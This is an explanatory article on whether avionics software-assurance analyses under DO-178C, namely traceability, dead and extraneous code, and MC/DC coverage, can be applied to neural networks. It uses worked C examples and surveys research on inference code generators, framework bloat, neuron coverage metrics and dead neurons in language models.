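# Can code-level assurance analyses be carried out on neural networks?

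## What do the standards mean by traceability and unused code?

Code-level assurance means building confidence in software by examining the code itself as well as how the finished product behaves. Developers of aircraft systems, medical devices and railway signalling do this because a fault in their software can kill people. Two analyses matter most here. In traceability analysis, developers record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. In the analysis of unused code, they look for code that no requirement calls for or no test reaches, then remove or justify it.

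Both analyses were developed for programs that people write by hand. In a neural network, a training procedure sets the weights, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and some networks have about a trillion of them. It is not obvious that anyone can trace an individual weight to a requirement or tell whether it is needed.

The clearest example is DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities around the world use to evaluate airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011 to replace the 1992 standard, DO-178B. Manufacturers produce the evidence and accredited evaluators check it. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes traceability as one of the proxies for the qualities that really matter, which are safety, reliability and predictability.

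### Levels and links

DO-178C sorts software into five assurance levels, and a safety assessment of the wider system determines which level applies. *DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing software for certification, lists the failure effect for each level. The table shows these effects alongside the traceability links and test coverage that developers must provide at each level. The coverage terms are defined below.

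| Level | Effect of a failure | Links that developers must show | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | System requirement, high-level requirement, low-level requirement, source code; tests to both kinds of software requirement | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | As for A | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | As for A | Statement |
| D | Minor | System requirement, high-level requirement; tests to high-level requirements | None |
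| E | No effect | None | None |

A high-level requirement states what the software must do, given the system's needs. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from it with no further information. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that engineers move from one to the other as they design the software, because they can split a requirement into smaller ones only after they have split the function into smaller functions.

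In Aravantinos and Diehl's example, a trace is a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement. An engineer types it in by hand. The comment doesn't formally prove anything, but writing it forces the engineer to think about why the code is there.

Traceability links run in both directions between requirements and code. If a requirement has no code, somebody usually forgot to implement it. Code with no requirement may be unnecessary, or may do something that nobody wanted. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), such code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the US aviation regulator for its own engineers, explains that evaluators had always checked both directions in practice. The 2011 text made this explicit and required developers to produce the trace data as a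 separate item.

DO-178C allows some requirements to have no parent because they come from a design decision rather than the needs of the system. It calls these derived requirements. Developers must state why each one exists and pass it to the people responsible for system safety, so that a programmer cannot justify a function merely by writing a requirement for it afterwards.

At level A, developers must also verify any compiler-generated instructions that do not trace directly to the source code. At level D, the required evidence does not include low-level requirements or source code. The reason, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revision, is that buyers of off-the-shelf software often cannot get these from the vendor. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel use this omission in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne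 Applications* (2022) to argue that a neural network could meet the standard at level D.

### What coverage adds

People write traces and can get them wrong, so structural coverage provides an independent check. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code ran. Statement coverage is complete when every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision, such as the expression that controls an "if" statement, to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own.

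MC/DC is a compromise that can require far fewer tests than exhaustive testing. A decision with *n* conditions has 2^*n* combinations of true and false, but MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, according to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools. For six conditions, that is at least 7 tests, compared with 64 for exhaustive testing.

Full coverage on the first attempt is not the norm. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a level B project for an unmanned aircraft in which the initial coverage results fell below expectations in several files. When that happens, somebody has to explain each gap. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, gives four possible explanations, and Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, pairs the same four with actions:

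- A requirement is missing. The code does something essential, but nobody wrote that down. Developers add the requirement and tests for it.
- A test is missing. The requirement exists and no test reaches its code. Developers add the test.
- The code is extraneous or dead. It traces to no requirement and the software does not need it. Developers remove it.
- The code is deactivated. It serves a requirement that applies only in some other configuration. Developers show that this configuration exists. The FAA guide adds that deactivated code must itself comply with the standard, which some developers had overlooked: they had assured only the mechanism that switches it off.

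Some gaps in coverage are justified. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) lists both defensive code that should never trigger in normal operation and states that would be unsafe to provoke on the real system. It requires every exclusion to have a written rationale and a link to the code it concerns.

DO-178C is stricter than NASA's guidance on extraneous code. Under NASA's guidance, a project may leave the code in place if the manager makes sure it cannot run by accident. DO-178C calls for removing it, except that it may remain in the source if developers demonstrate that it is absent from the executable program and have procedures to keep it out of later releases.

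### A worked example

In a hypothetical aircraft, the high-level requirement HLR-3 states that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 ft with its landing gear up. The low-level requirement, LLR-12, reads: "Return true if `altitude_ft` is less than 500 and `gear_up` is true; otherwise return false." Engineers once added a test mode to silence the warning while they worked on the unit at a bench. They later abandoned the mode and deleted the command that switched it on, but left its branch in the code.

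```c
int test_mode = 0;            /* nothing sets this any more */

bool gear_warning(int altitude_ft, bool gear_up)
{
    if (test_mode == 1) {
        return false;         /* keep the horn quiet */
    }
    if (altitude_ft < 500 && gear_up) {   /* LLR-12 */
        return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

The trace table for this function is short.

| Part of the code | Low-level requirement | High-level requirement | Tests |
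|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude-and-gear decision and its two results | LLR-12 | HLR-3 | T1, T2, T3 |
| Test-mode branch | None | None | None |
| Variable `test_mode` | None | None | None |

The altitude-and-gear decision has two conditions, so MC/DC needs three tests.

| Test | Altitude | Gear | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 400 ft | Up | Warning sounds |
| T2 | 600 ft | Up | Silence |
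| T3 | 400 ft | Down | Silence |

Only the altitude changes between T1 and T2, and only the gear changes between T1 and T3. The result changes in both cases. Testing the remaining combination, 600 ft with the gear down, would add nothing to MC/DC.

Suppose that the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", and a tester tried only 400 ft with the gear up and 600 ft with the gear down. Both tests would pass, even though they run every statement that serves LLR-12 and the decision comes out both true and false. MC/DC also requires a test in which the altitude alone changes the result, such as 400 ft with the gear down. The faulty program would sound the horn in that test when it should stay silent, so the tester would find the mistake.

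All three tests pass, but the coverage tool reports that the first `return false`, in the leftover branch, never ran and that the decision on `test_mode` was never true. The team considers the four explanations. Nobody wants the horn silent at 400 ft with the gear up, so no requirement is missing, and without a requirement there is no test to write. No configuration of the product uses the test mode, so the branch is not deactivated code either. It is extraneous code, and because nothing can set `test_mode` any more, it is also dead code. The team deletes the branch and the variable, runs the three tests again, and gets full coverage.

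The trace table would have exposed the branch before anyone ran a test. Traceability and coverage analysis overlap, but each catches things that the other misses. If ordinary tests happened to execute an unwanted branch, such as one that writes every altitude reading to a forgotten log, coverage would show nothing wrong, and only the missing link to a requirement would reveal it. Conversely, an engineer can put a plausible requirement number above code that has little to do with that requirement, and low coverage from the requirement's tests may be the only sign of the mismatch.

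### Do the definitions reach data?

The team in the example deleted a variable as well as a branch. The variable mattered because DO-178C's definitions cover data as well as code. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, quote the glossary entry for dead code, which begins "Executable Object Code (or data)". Dead code is code that cannot run, or data that cannot be used, in any operational configuration of the program, and that exists because of a development error and traces to no requirement. According to the 2012 guide to the revision, the wider category of extraneous code also includes data, whether or not the program ever exercises the code or data.

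The analysis therefore covers a neural network's weights even though they are data, but the definitions fit them badly. Developers set all the weights intentionally through training, and in a plain network the software uses every weight on every input, so hardly any weight is dead in DO-178C's sense. Whether a weight is extraneous depends on what counts as a trace, but the answer isn't useful to an evaluator either way. If a single requirement for the whole network is enough, no weight is extraneous. If each weight needs its own justification, probably all of them are.

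DO-178C has a category, the parameter data item, for data that changes how a program behaves without changing its code, such as a configuration table. High-level requirements must describe the item's structure, the attributes of its elements and, where applicable, their values, and developers must verify that the file contains no unintended element. Dmitriev and colleagues rejected this category for neural network weights, although it seems to fit them, because the standard also requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. They judge this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks that people cannot read.

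MISRA C, a widely used set of coding rules for the C language, also bans "dead code" but uses the term differently, for an operation that runs but could be removed without changing what the program does. Bagnara and colleagues call this effectless code to keep the two meanings apart. Effectless code is much harder to rule out than unreachable code. No algorithm can decide for every program whether a given line is reachable, but developers can settle the matter for a particular program by running system tests until every statement has executed. To rule out effectless code, they would have to take every combination of operations and show that deleting it changes the program's behaviour for at least one input, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the program. Bagnara and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove compliance with the rule in general, and they propose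 that developers should only have to minimise effectless code that has no justification. This second sense of "unused" suits a neural network better, because one can always ask whether a weight makes any difference to the output.

### What the two demands protect against

Traceability protects against missing functions and against functions that no requirement calls for. The rule on unused code protects against unneeded code running inadvertently. For this reason, NASA treats code that engineers merely believe to be unreachable as a residual risk. In the landing-gear example, one corrupted memory cell could set `test_mode` to 1 and silence the warning during a real approach.

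Security evaluators arrived at the same two demands. The US Department of Defense issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in the 1980s. For class B3, developers had to keep code that was not essential to enforcing the security policy out of the trusted part of the system. For A1, the highest class, they also had to write a formal specification and show that the implementation corresponded to it. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, includes both ideas in its development requirements. At the higher assurance levels, developers must map the design to the source code, and at the top they must also keep the internals of the security functions as simple as they can. In aviation the concern is that a forgotten branch will run by accident, whereas security evaluators are concerned with an attacker who might find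 or have planted one.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that engineers assemble from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of further weights that engineers call biases, and *f* is some simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The number, size and arrangement of the layers make up the architecture, which people design.

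A network with two inputs and one output can implement the landing-gear warning. Let *a* be 1 when the altitude is below 500 ft and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be 1 when the gear is up and 0 otherwise. The network computes *a* + *g* − 1.5 and sounds the horn if the result is positive. That happens only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "and". With −0.5 in place of −1.5, it computes "or". The program statements are identical in both cases, so code coverage reveals little about a network.

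A person can pick the numbers in this toy network, but training sets them in a real one. Developers collect examples, often labelled with the correct answer, and choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. A training program runs the network on the examples, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this many times. The loss function affects the final weights but is not part of the delivered product. Training produces a file of weights, which Aravantinos and Diehl class as memory rather than code because training changes only the values the program reads, not the program's text.

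Using the trained network is called inference. Inference software is an ordinary program that reads the weights and an input and computes the output. Developers usually freeze the weights before inference, but some systems keep learning in operation, which makes assurance even harder.

The number of weights grows quickly with the width of the layers. One layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has about a million weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. The companies with the leading closed models have mostly stopped publishing the number of weights. A reviewer who checked one of GPT-3's weights every second, without a break, would need about 5,500 years.

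## Can the program that runs a network pass these analyses?

The program that runs a network can pass both analyses if developers write it with that aim. They can trace each step of the inference software to a requirement and delete any code that has none. But the program can pass both analyses completely while the network gives wrong answers, and this can happen even with a network of only six weights.

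### An example with six weights

The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units, which are intermediate values between the input and the output. The first unit computes max(0, x1 − x2) and the second computes max(0, x2 − x1). The output is their sum. At most one difference is positive, so the result is |x1 − x2|, the distance between the two numbers. This matches the high-level requirement, "Return the distance between the two inputs." All the biases are zero, so the program leaves them out.

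```c
double w_hidden[2][2] = {{ 1, -1},      /* x1 - x2 */
                         {-1,  1}};     /* x2 - x1 */
double w_out[2] = {1, 1};

double run_network(double x1, double x2)
{
    double y = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        double h = w_hidden[i][0] * x1
                 + w_hidden[i][1] * x2;     /* LLR-1 */
        if (h < 0) {
            h = 0;                          /* LLR-2 */
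        }
        y = y + w_out[i] * h;               /* LLR-3 */
    }
    return y;
}
```

| Low-level requirement | Text |
|---|---|
| LLR-1 | For each hidden unit, multiply each input by its weight and add the products. |
| LLR-2 | If the sum is negative, replace it with zero. |
| LLR-3 | Multiply each hidden unit's value by its output weight, add the products and return the total. |

Every statement serves one of these requirements, so the program contains no extraneous code.

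A tester runs one test, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. On the first pass through the loop, `h` is 1, the decision `h < 0` is false, and `y` becomes 1. On the second pass, `h` is −1, the decision is true, the program sets `h` to zero, and `y` stays at 1. The required answer is 1, so the test passes. Every statement has run, and the decision has been both true and false. Since the decision has only one condition, MC/DC is also complete.

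If training had produced 0 instead of 1 for the second output weight, the program text would not change, and the same test would still pass with full coverage.

| Input (x1, x2) | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Required output | Output with weights 1 and 1 | Output with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The faulty network is wrong whenever x2 is greater than x1. The test cannot detect this because its input, (1, 0), makes the second output weight multiply a zero, so the test passes whatever that weight is. If the weight were a million, the network would still pass, but it would return a million for (0, 1).

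The same test is good for finding mistakes in the code. If a programmer forgot the `if` statement, the two differences would cancel out, the program would return 0 for every input, and the test would fail immediately.

A careful tester would probably think to try an input with x2 greater than x1, since the high-level requirement covers that case too, but nothing in the coverage report would prompt it. In the landing-gear example, the mistake was inside a decision, so MC/DC required the one test that exposed the wrong operator. Here the mistake is in the data, and the tool reports full coverage without a test of that case. Guessing which further inputs to try is much harder for a network that takes a photograph as input.

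Larger networks have the same problem. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested networks for tasks such as steering cars and detecting malware. For most of them, one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the network's units. *DeepXplore* then searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A code coverage tool would not have distinguished the two photographs, because the program runs the same statements for both.

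Dmitriev and colleagues apply this result to aviation. They argue that developers can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for a network, but that the coverage figures do not represent what the network does, so developers need another way to look for unintended functions.

### Programs written to be traced

Code coverage and traceability are still worth having for the inference software, because an error there can produce wrong outputs even when the weights are good. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel left this work out of their case study of a runway-sign reader because they considered it conventional.

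ACETONE is the most developed attempt to produce such a program for aircraft. It is a code generator from ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory, Airbus and the University of Toulouse. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, designed it to turn a trained network into C code and named traceability among its safety objectives. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe how it works:

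1. A parser reads a file that describes the trained network and makes a list of its layers, recording what each layer computes and which other layers it takes its input from.
2. A scheduler puts the layers in order, so that no layer runs before its inputs are ready.
3. The generator writes a block of C for each layer from a template, which the user can replace. It places the blocks one after another in a single function and adds short pieces of code that pass each layer's output to the next.

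An engineer can read the resulting program from top to bottom. Each block has a comment with the name of its layer, so a reviewer can trace each layer from the network's description to the code and back. The memory for each layer's output is fixed in advance. The program contains code only for the layers in this particular network, so an analysis of unused code will find little.

These traces connect code only to the network's layers. A reviewer can establish that a certain loop performs the first convolution, which slides a small table of weights across an image. But the reviewer can't trace the loop to something the aircraft needs, such as finding the edge of a runway, because what the convolution detects depends on the weights.

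One of ACETONE's two other aims is for the C program to give the same answers as the software that trained the network, apart from small rounding differences. If the two programs gave different answers, test results from one would be weak evidence about the other. A joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold when the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft's.

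The second aim is to know the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor. This matters because even a correct warning is useless to a pilot if it arrives too late. The generated code has a simple, fixed structure, so the OTAWA tool can analyse it to calculate an upper bound on this time.

Template-based generators also exist outside aviation. *A lightweight C Code Generator for Heterogeneous TinyML Systems* (2026) describes one for small embedded devices. It generates C source code that people can read and edit, and leaves compilation to the tools that come with the hardware.

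ACETONE handles networks with frozen weights in which data flows only from input to output, and Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend it for small and medium-sized ones. The board's memory limits the network's size. Large language models are far outside this range, but not because they would need too many program statements. In the six-weight example, going from two hidden units to a million would enlarge the tables and change a number in the `for` line, but the trace table would stay the same. In principle, someone could write a short, fully traced program for a language model. It would probably be too slow to use, and developers write much bigger programs to make them faster.

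### What ordinary frameworks contain

Most developers run networks with a framework, a general-purpose collection of software such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. A framework supports many kinds of network and hardware, so any one application uses only part of it. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) measured how much of a framework applications use.

Their tool, Negativa-ML, first runs a workload, such as a network classifying a batch of images, and records which functions it uses. Recording is harder for code on a graphics processor (GPU), the highly parallel chip that does most of the arithmetic. The main processor starts each GPU routine, or kernel, and must look it up by name before its first use. Negativa-ML intercepts that lookup and records the name. It then finds the part of the library file that contains the kernel, keeps that part, and overwrites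 the unused parts with zeros. Zhang and Ali-Eldin ran the workload again with the reduced libraries and found no differences in the final results.

They tried ten workloads on four frameworks with more than 300 library files. The table shows four of the workloads, all inference. MobileNetV2 is an image classifier with 4.3 million weights, and the version of Llama 2 used here is a language model with 7 billion.

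| Framework | Network | Size of libraries (removed) | Main-processor functions (removed) | GPU code (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MobileNetV2 | 3,569 MB (55%) | 616,000 (93%) | 2,103 MB (75%) |
| TensorFlow | MobileNetV2 | 3,087 MB (47%) | 984,000 (65%) | 1,603 MB (72%) |
| vLLM | Llama 2 | 3,884 MB (48%) | 873,000 (93%) | 1,901 MB (72%) |
| Transformers | Llama 2 | 2,860 MB (53%) | 582,000 (92%) | 1,592 MB (71%) |

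In every workload, more than 80% of the unused GPU code sections that the tool removed had been compiled for a different type of GPU than the one in use. One PyTorch library contained versions for six types.

Removing unused code also improves security. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, an earlier study by Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, examined 15 machine-learning containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. It found that unneeded material made up as much as 80% of a container's size and worsened its security vulnerabilities.

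These measurements show that developers can remove a great deal of code, but they are much less thorough than DO-178C's analysis. Negativa-ML counts code as unused if one particular workload did not call it, and it has no requirements to compare the code with. A function that handles a damaged input file might never run during the measurement, and the tool would delete it even if a requirement called for it. Running the same workload again would not reveal that the function was missing. Under DO-178C, somebody would have to explain each unused function before deleting it.

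Developers would also have to trace all the code that remains, which is about 43,000 functions in the PyTorch example. TensorFlow runs the same image classifier with roughly 340,000. Zhang and Ali-Eldin suspect that some of these functions run without contributing anything useful, which they call "used bloat". This code resembles the effectless code that Bagnara and colleagues found hard to rule out. Negativa-ML can't detect it because it runs.

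They repeated the measurements on nine larger setups, each spreading a language model over eight GPUs, with models from 7 billion to 141 billion weights. With vLLM, the tool removed 54% of the library size and 93% of the main-processor functions in all nine cases, so a model twenty times larger needs almost the same program. An evaluator who studies only the inference software will therefore find little to explain why two models behave very differently.

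### Closed libraries and parallel hardware

DO-178C requires links from requirements to source code at level C and above, but outsiders don't have the source code for some GPU software. PyTorch relies on Nvidia's cuDNN and cuBLAS, which are proprietary. Its four largest libraries include files from both, and each of the four is 68% to 91% GPU code. Nvidia also doesn't publish the format in which GPU code is stored, so Zhang and Ali-Eldin had to work out part of its structure.

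Even then, they could only see which kernels the main processor had started, not those that other kernels had started on the GPU. So they kept the whole of each compiled file that contained a used kernel, because a kernel and any others it starts are always in the same file. This is a safe way to shrink a library, but it is much coarser than structural coverage, which would show which statements within a kernel had run.

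A developer could avoid the closed libraries by writing the GPU code from scratch, but parallel hardware creates other difficulties. One is that the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, because computers round after each one. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and may add the parts in a different order from the program that the developer used for testing. The developer then has to decide how large a difference to accept.

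Timing is harder still. According to Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, the aircraft industry is moving from single-core to multi-core processors and isn't yet ready for dedicated accelerators, which are chips built for fast network arithmetic. They extended ACETONE to divide a network's layers among the cores, on a schedule fixed before the program runs. When one core needs a result from another, the sender writes it to shared memory and changes a flag, and the receiver waits for the flag to change before copying the result.

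This adds code and data that have no counterpart in the network's description. Under DO-178C, developers would presumably have to cover them with derived requirements. With *m* cores, the method needs up to 2*m*(*m* − 1) extra variables, which is 24 for four cores and 760 for twenty. Safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once because of the cost of certification.

The team tested the extension on an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, a 2014 design. OTAWA's bound was 29 billion processor cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The gain was only 8% because the two slowest layers can't run in parallel with anything else. The overall gain measured on a real four-core chip was also 8%. In the part of the network that does run in parallel, the predicted gain was 46% and the measured gain 31%. The team attributes the shortfall to cores waiting for each other before they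 write.

The timing evidence has two gaps. OTAWA does not support the chip on the team's board, so the bounds are for a different processor from the one used in the experiment. The team also did not analyse how cores slow each other down when they use shared memory at once, but added a margin to every bound to allow for it. In the experiment, this interference was heavy when all four cores loaded the input. A trustworthy bound is likely to be harder to obtain for a GPU, which has far more processing units competing for memory.

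### Could the weights count as a configuration file?

Developers who accept that the program reveals little about the network's behaviour might try to bring the weights under DO-178C as a parameter data item, the standard's category for configuration files. This would be convenient because they could retrain the network and replace the file without changing the program. Cima and colleagues make a similar distinction between data and code, writing that both drive the function in machine learning, "instead of code only".

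For ordinary configuration data, the required checks are manageable. Suppose the landing-gear program read its 500 ft threshold from a file. The requirements would state that the file contains one whole number, 500, in feet. An engineer could compare the file with that statement, confirm that it contains nothing else, and test the warning just above and below the threshold. The number is meaningful by itself, and its effect is easy to describe for every possible altitude.

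The six-weight network can pass as well. Its requirements would list six numbers, their order and their values. Developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from them, and two cases are enough:

- If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second hidden unit is zero and the output is x1 − x2.
- If x2 is larger, the first hidden unit is zero and the output is x2 − x1.

Both cases agree with the high-level requirement, so the network is correct for every input, apart from rounding. When the second output weight is 0, the second case gives 0 instead of x2 − x1, so applying the rule for parameter data items reveals a fault that full structural coverage missed.

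The method becomes impractical as networks grow. For a given input, each hidden unit of this kind either passes on its value or outputs zero. Once developers know which units do which, the network reduces to a simple formula they can check. Two units allow four combinations, a hundred allow 2^100 (about 10^30), and MobileNetV2 has thousands of units. Many combinations can never occur, but working out which ones is itself hard.

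Developers would also need a specification to check each formula against. "Return the distance between the two inputs" defines the right answer for every pair of numbers, but "Recognise a runway" does not define it for every possible arrangement of pixels.

Copying the trained values into the requirements would satisfy the rule on paper, because the file would match them and no element would be unintended. This would show that nobody altered the file after training, which is useful, but it wouldn't verify the behaviour that results from the values. If training had produced the faulty 0, the requirement would also be 0, and the file would still match.

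This is why Dmitriev and colleagues reject the category for large networks, though they don't say how many weights are too many. Their argument depends on people being unable to understand the model, so it is weaker for a small network whose behaviour a computer can prove without anyone reading the weights. It still holds for a network with billions of weights, because nobody can verify all the resulting behaviour. For their own level D argument, they treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements instead.

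## Can unused parts of a trained network be found and deleted?

Even if nobody can verify what billions of weights do, developers might be able to delete the ones a network doesn't need, which would leave less to explain. To do this safely, they have to define "unused". Researchers test whether a part of the network never activates, has weights close to zero, or can be removed with little effect on the network's score. None of these tests shows that the part is unnecessary for every input.

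### Coverage measured on neurons

Code coverage cannot find unused parts of a network because the same statements run for every input. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons, another name for units such as the two hidden ones in the |x1 − x2| network. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its value above a chosen threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T*,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose value exceeds *t* for some input in *T*) / (total number of neurons).

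In the |x1 − x2| network, with a threshold of zero, the test (1, 0) activates only the first hidden unit, so neuron coverage is 50%. To raise it, a tester must add an input in which x2 is larger than x1, such as (0, 1). That test exposes the faulty output weight of 0, which had gone undetected despite full code coverage.

But a network can have full neuron coverage and still be wrong. Suppose training had made the first hidden unit compute max(0, x1 − 2·x2) instead of max(0, x1 − x2). The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both pass and together activate both units, but for (3, 1) the network would return 1 instead of 2.

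Researchers have proposed finer measures, such as k-multisection coverage, which appears in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Testers record each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training data, divide that range into *k* sections, and count how many sections the tests reach.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treat each neuron as a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Under their sign-sign coverage, the tests must include, for each neuron *a* and each neuron *b* in the next layer, two inputs between which:

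- *a* switches between active and inactive;
- every other neuron in *a*'s layer stays as it was;
- *b* switches between active and inactive.

Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a change in value. The aim, according to *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is for tests to show that each feature occurs and that simple features affect the more complex features built from them.

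In the |x1 − x2| network, changing the input from (1, 0) to (0, 0) switches the first hidden unit off, leaves the second off, and lowers the output from 1 to 0. This pair therefore meets the sign-sign coverage criterion for the first unit and the output. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0) meet it for the second unit. If the second unit's output weight were 0, no pair of inputs could meet the criterion for that unit, and a tester would have to ask why. But all three tests still pass when the first unit computes max(0, x1 − 2·x2), so sign-sign coverage misses that fault too.

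*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that certification procedures are more likely to adopt metrics like these because they resemble established software metrics. Sign-sign coverage takes a lot of computation for large models. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons, so 10,000 tests on a network with half a million neurons would take more than 10^19 steps.

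### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, through three networks and covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But a demanding measure is useful only if the tests that score well on it are better at finding faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, which is a network's resistance to small changes in its input.

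In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models with up to 7 billion weights, leaving out sign-sign coverage because it takes too much computation. In one experiment, they altered texts slightly and compared the altered texts that a model misclassified with those it still classified correctly. If coverage tracked faults, the misclassified texts should have added much more coverage than the others, but they added only 0.32% more. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from the texts being new to the test set, whether or not the model got them wrong.

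The measures were better at detecting variety. Coverage rose as expected with more diverse texts in 26 of 33 configurations, and with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the search for new tests, they found slightly more inputs that fooled the model (the paper gives the increase as both 3.35% and 4.56%). Testers can therefore use neuron coverage to detect that a set of tests is too narrow, but high coverage is weak evidence that the network is correct.

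A low coverage figure is also hard to interpret. When tests miss a branch of ordinary code, an engineer can read the branch to work out why. Engineers usually cannot read an inactive neuron in a large network this way, so its inactivity could mean that the neuron is useless or that the tests are incomplete.

### Neurons that never activate

Suppose that every test of the |x1 − x2| network has x1 at least as large as x2. The second hidden unit then outputs zero in every test, so it looks unused. A developer deletes it, along with its two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and runs the tests again. Every output is unchanged. But the smaller network returns 0 whenever x2 is larger than x1, so it is wrong for half of all possible inputs.

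Researchers face the same uncertainty with large models, in which they have found many neurons that never activate. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied models from Meta's OPT family with between 125 million and 66 billion weights. OPT uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an inactive neuron's output is exactly zero. They ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text through the models. In some layers of the largest of these models, over 70% of the neurons never activated.

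Nearly all of these neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that the neurons either can never activate or respond to patterns so rare that none appeared in the data. The second explanation is plausible for at least some neurons, because they also found neurons in the same early layers that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model had 5,351 neurons that detect particular tokens, and a neuron for a rare enough word would look dead.

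A neuron that never activates on a sample of 20 million tokens may still activate on others. If tokens were independent of each other, this result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the neuron activates less often than about once in 7 million tokens. A service that handles a billion tokens a day could still activate it 150 times a day.

Dead neurons are harder to define in newer models. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU have largely replaced ReLU, and they don't naturally produce zeros. SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) therefore counted a neuron in these models as dead if its value stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, and they measured the first, middle and last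 layers.

| Model | Function | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

By this measure, the SiLU models have almost nothing to delete. But the cut-off of 0.1 is a convention, and a small value still matters if a large weight multiplies it. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) notes that researchers typically treat the negative range of functions like SiLU as inert, although a network can use it for computation.

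The way developers train a model also affects how many neurons go unused. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined models trained with Muon, a popular method for deciding how much to change each weight at each step. They found that Muon can keep giving some neurons tiny changes, so these neurons never learn to contribute much. They classified as dead about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, and about 28.6% of the neurons in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, which has 33.4 billion weights.

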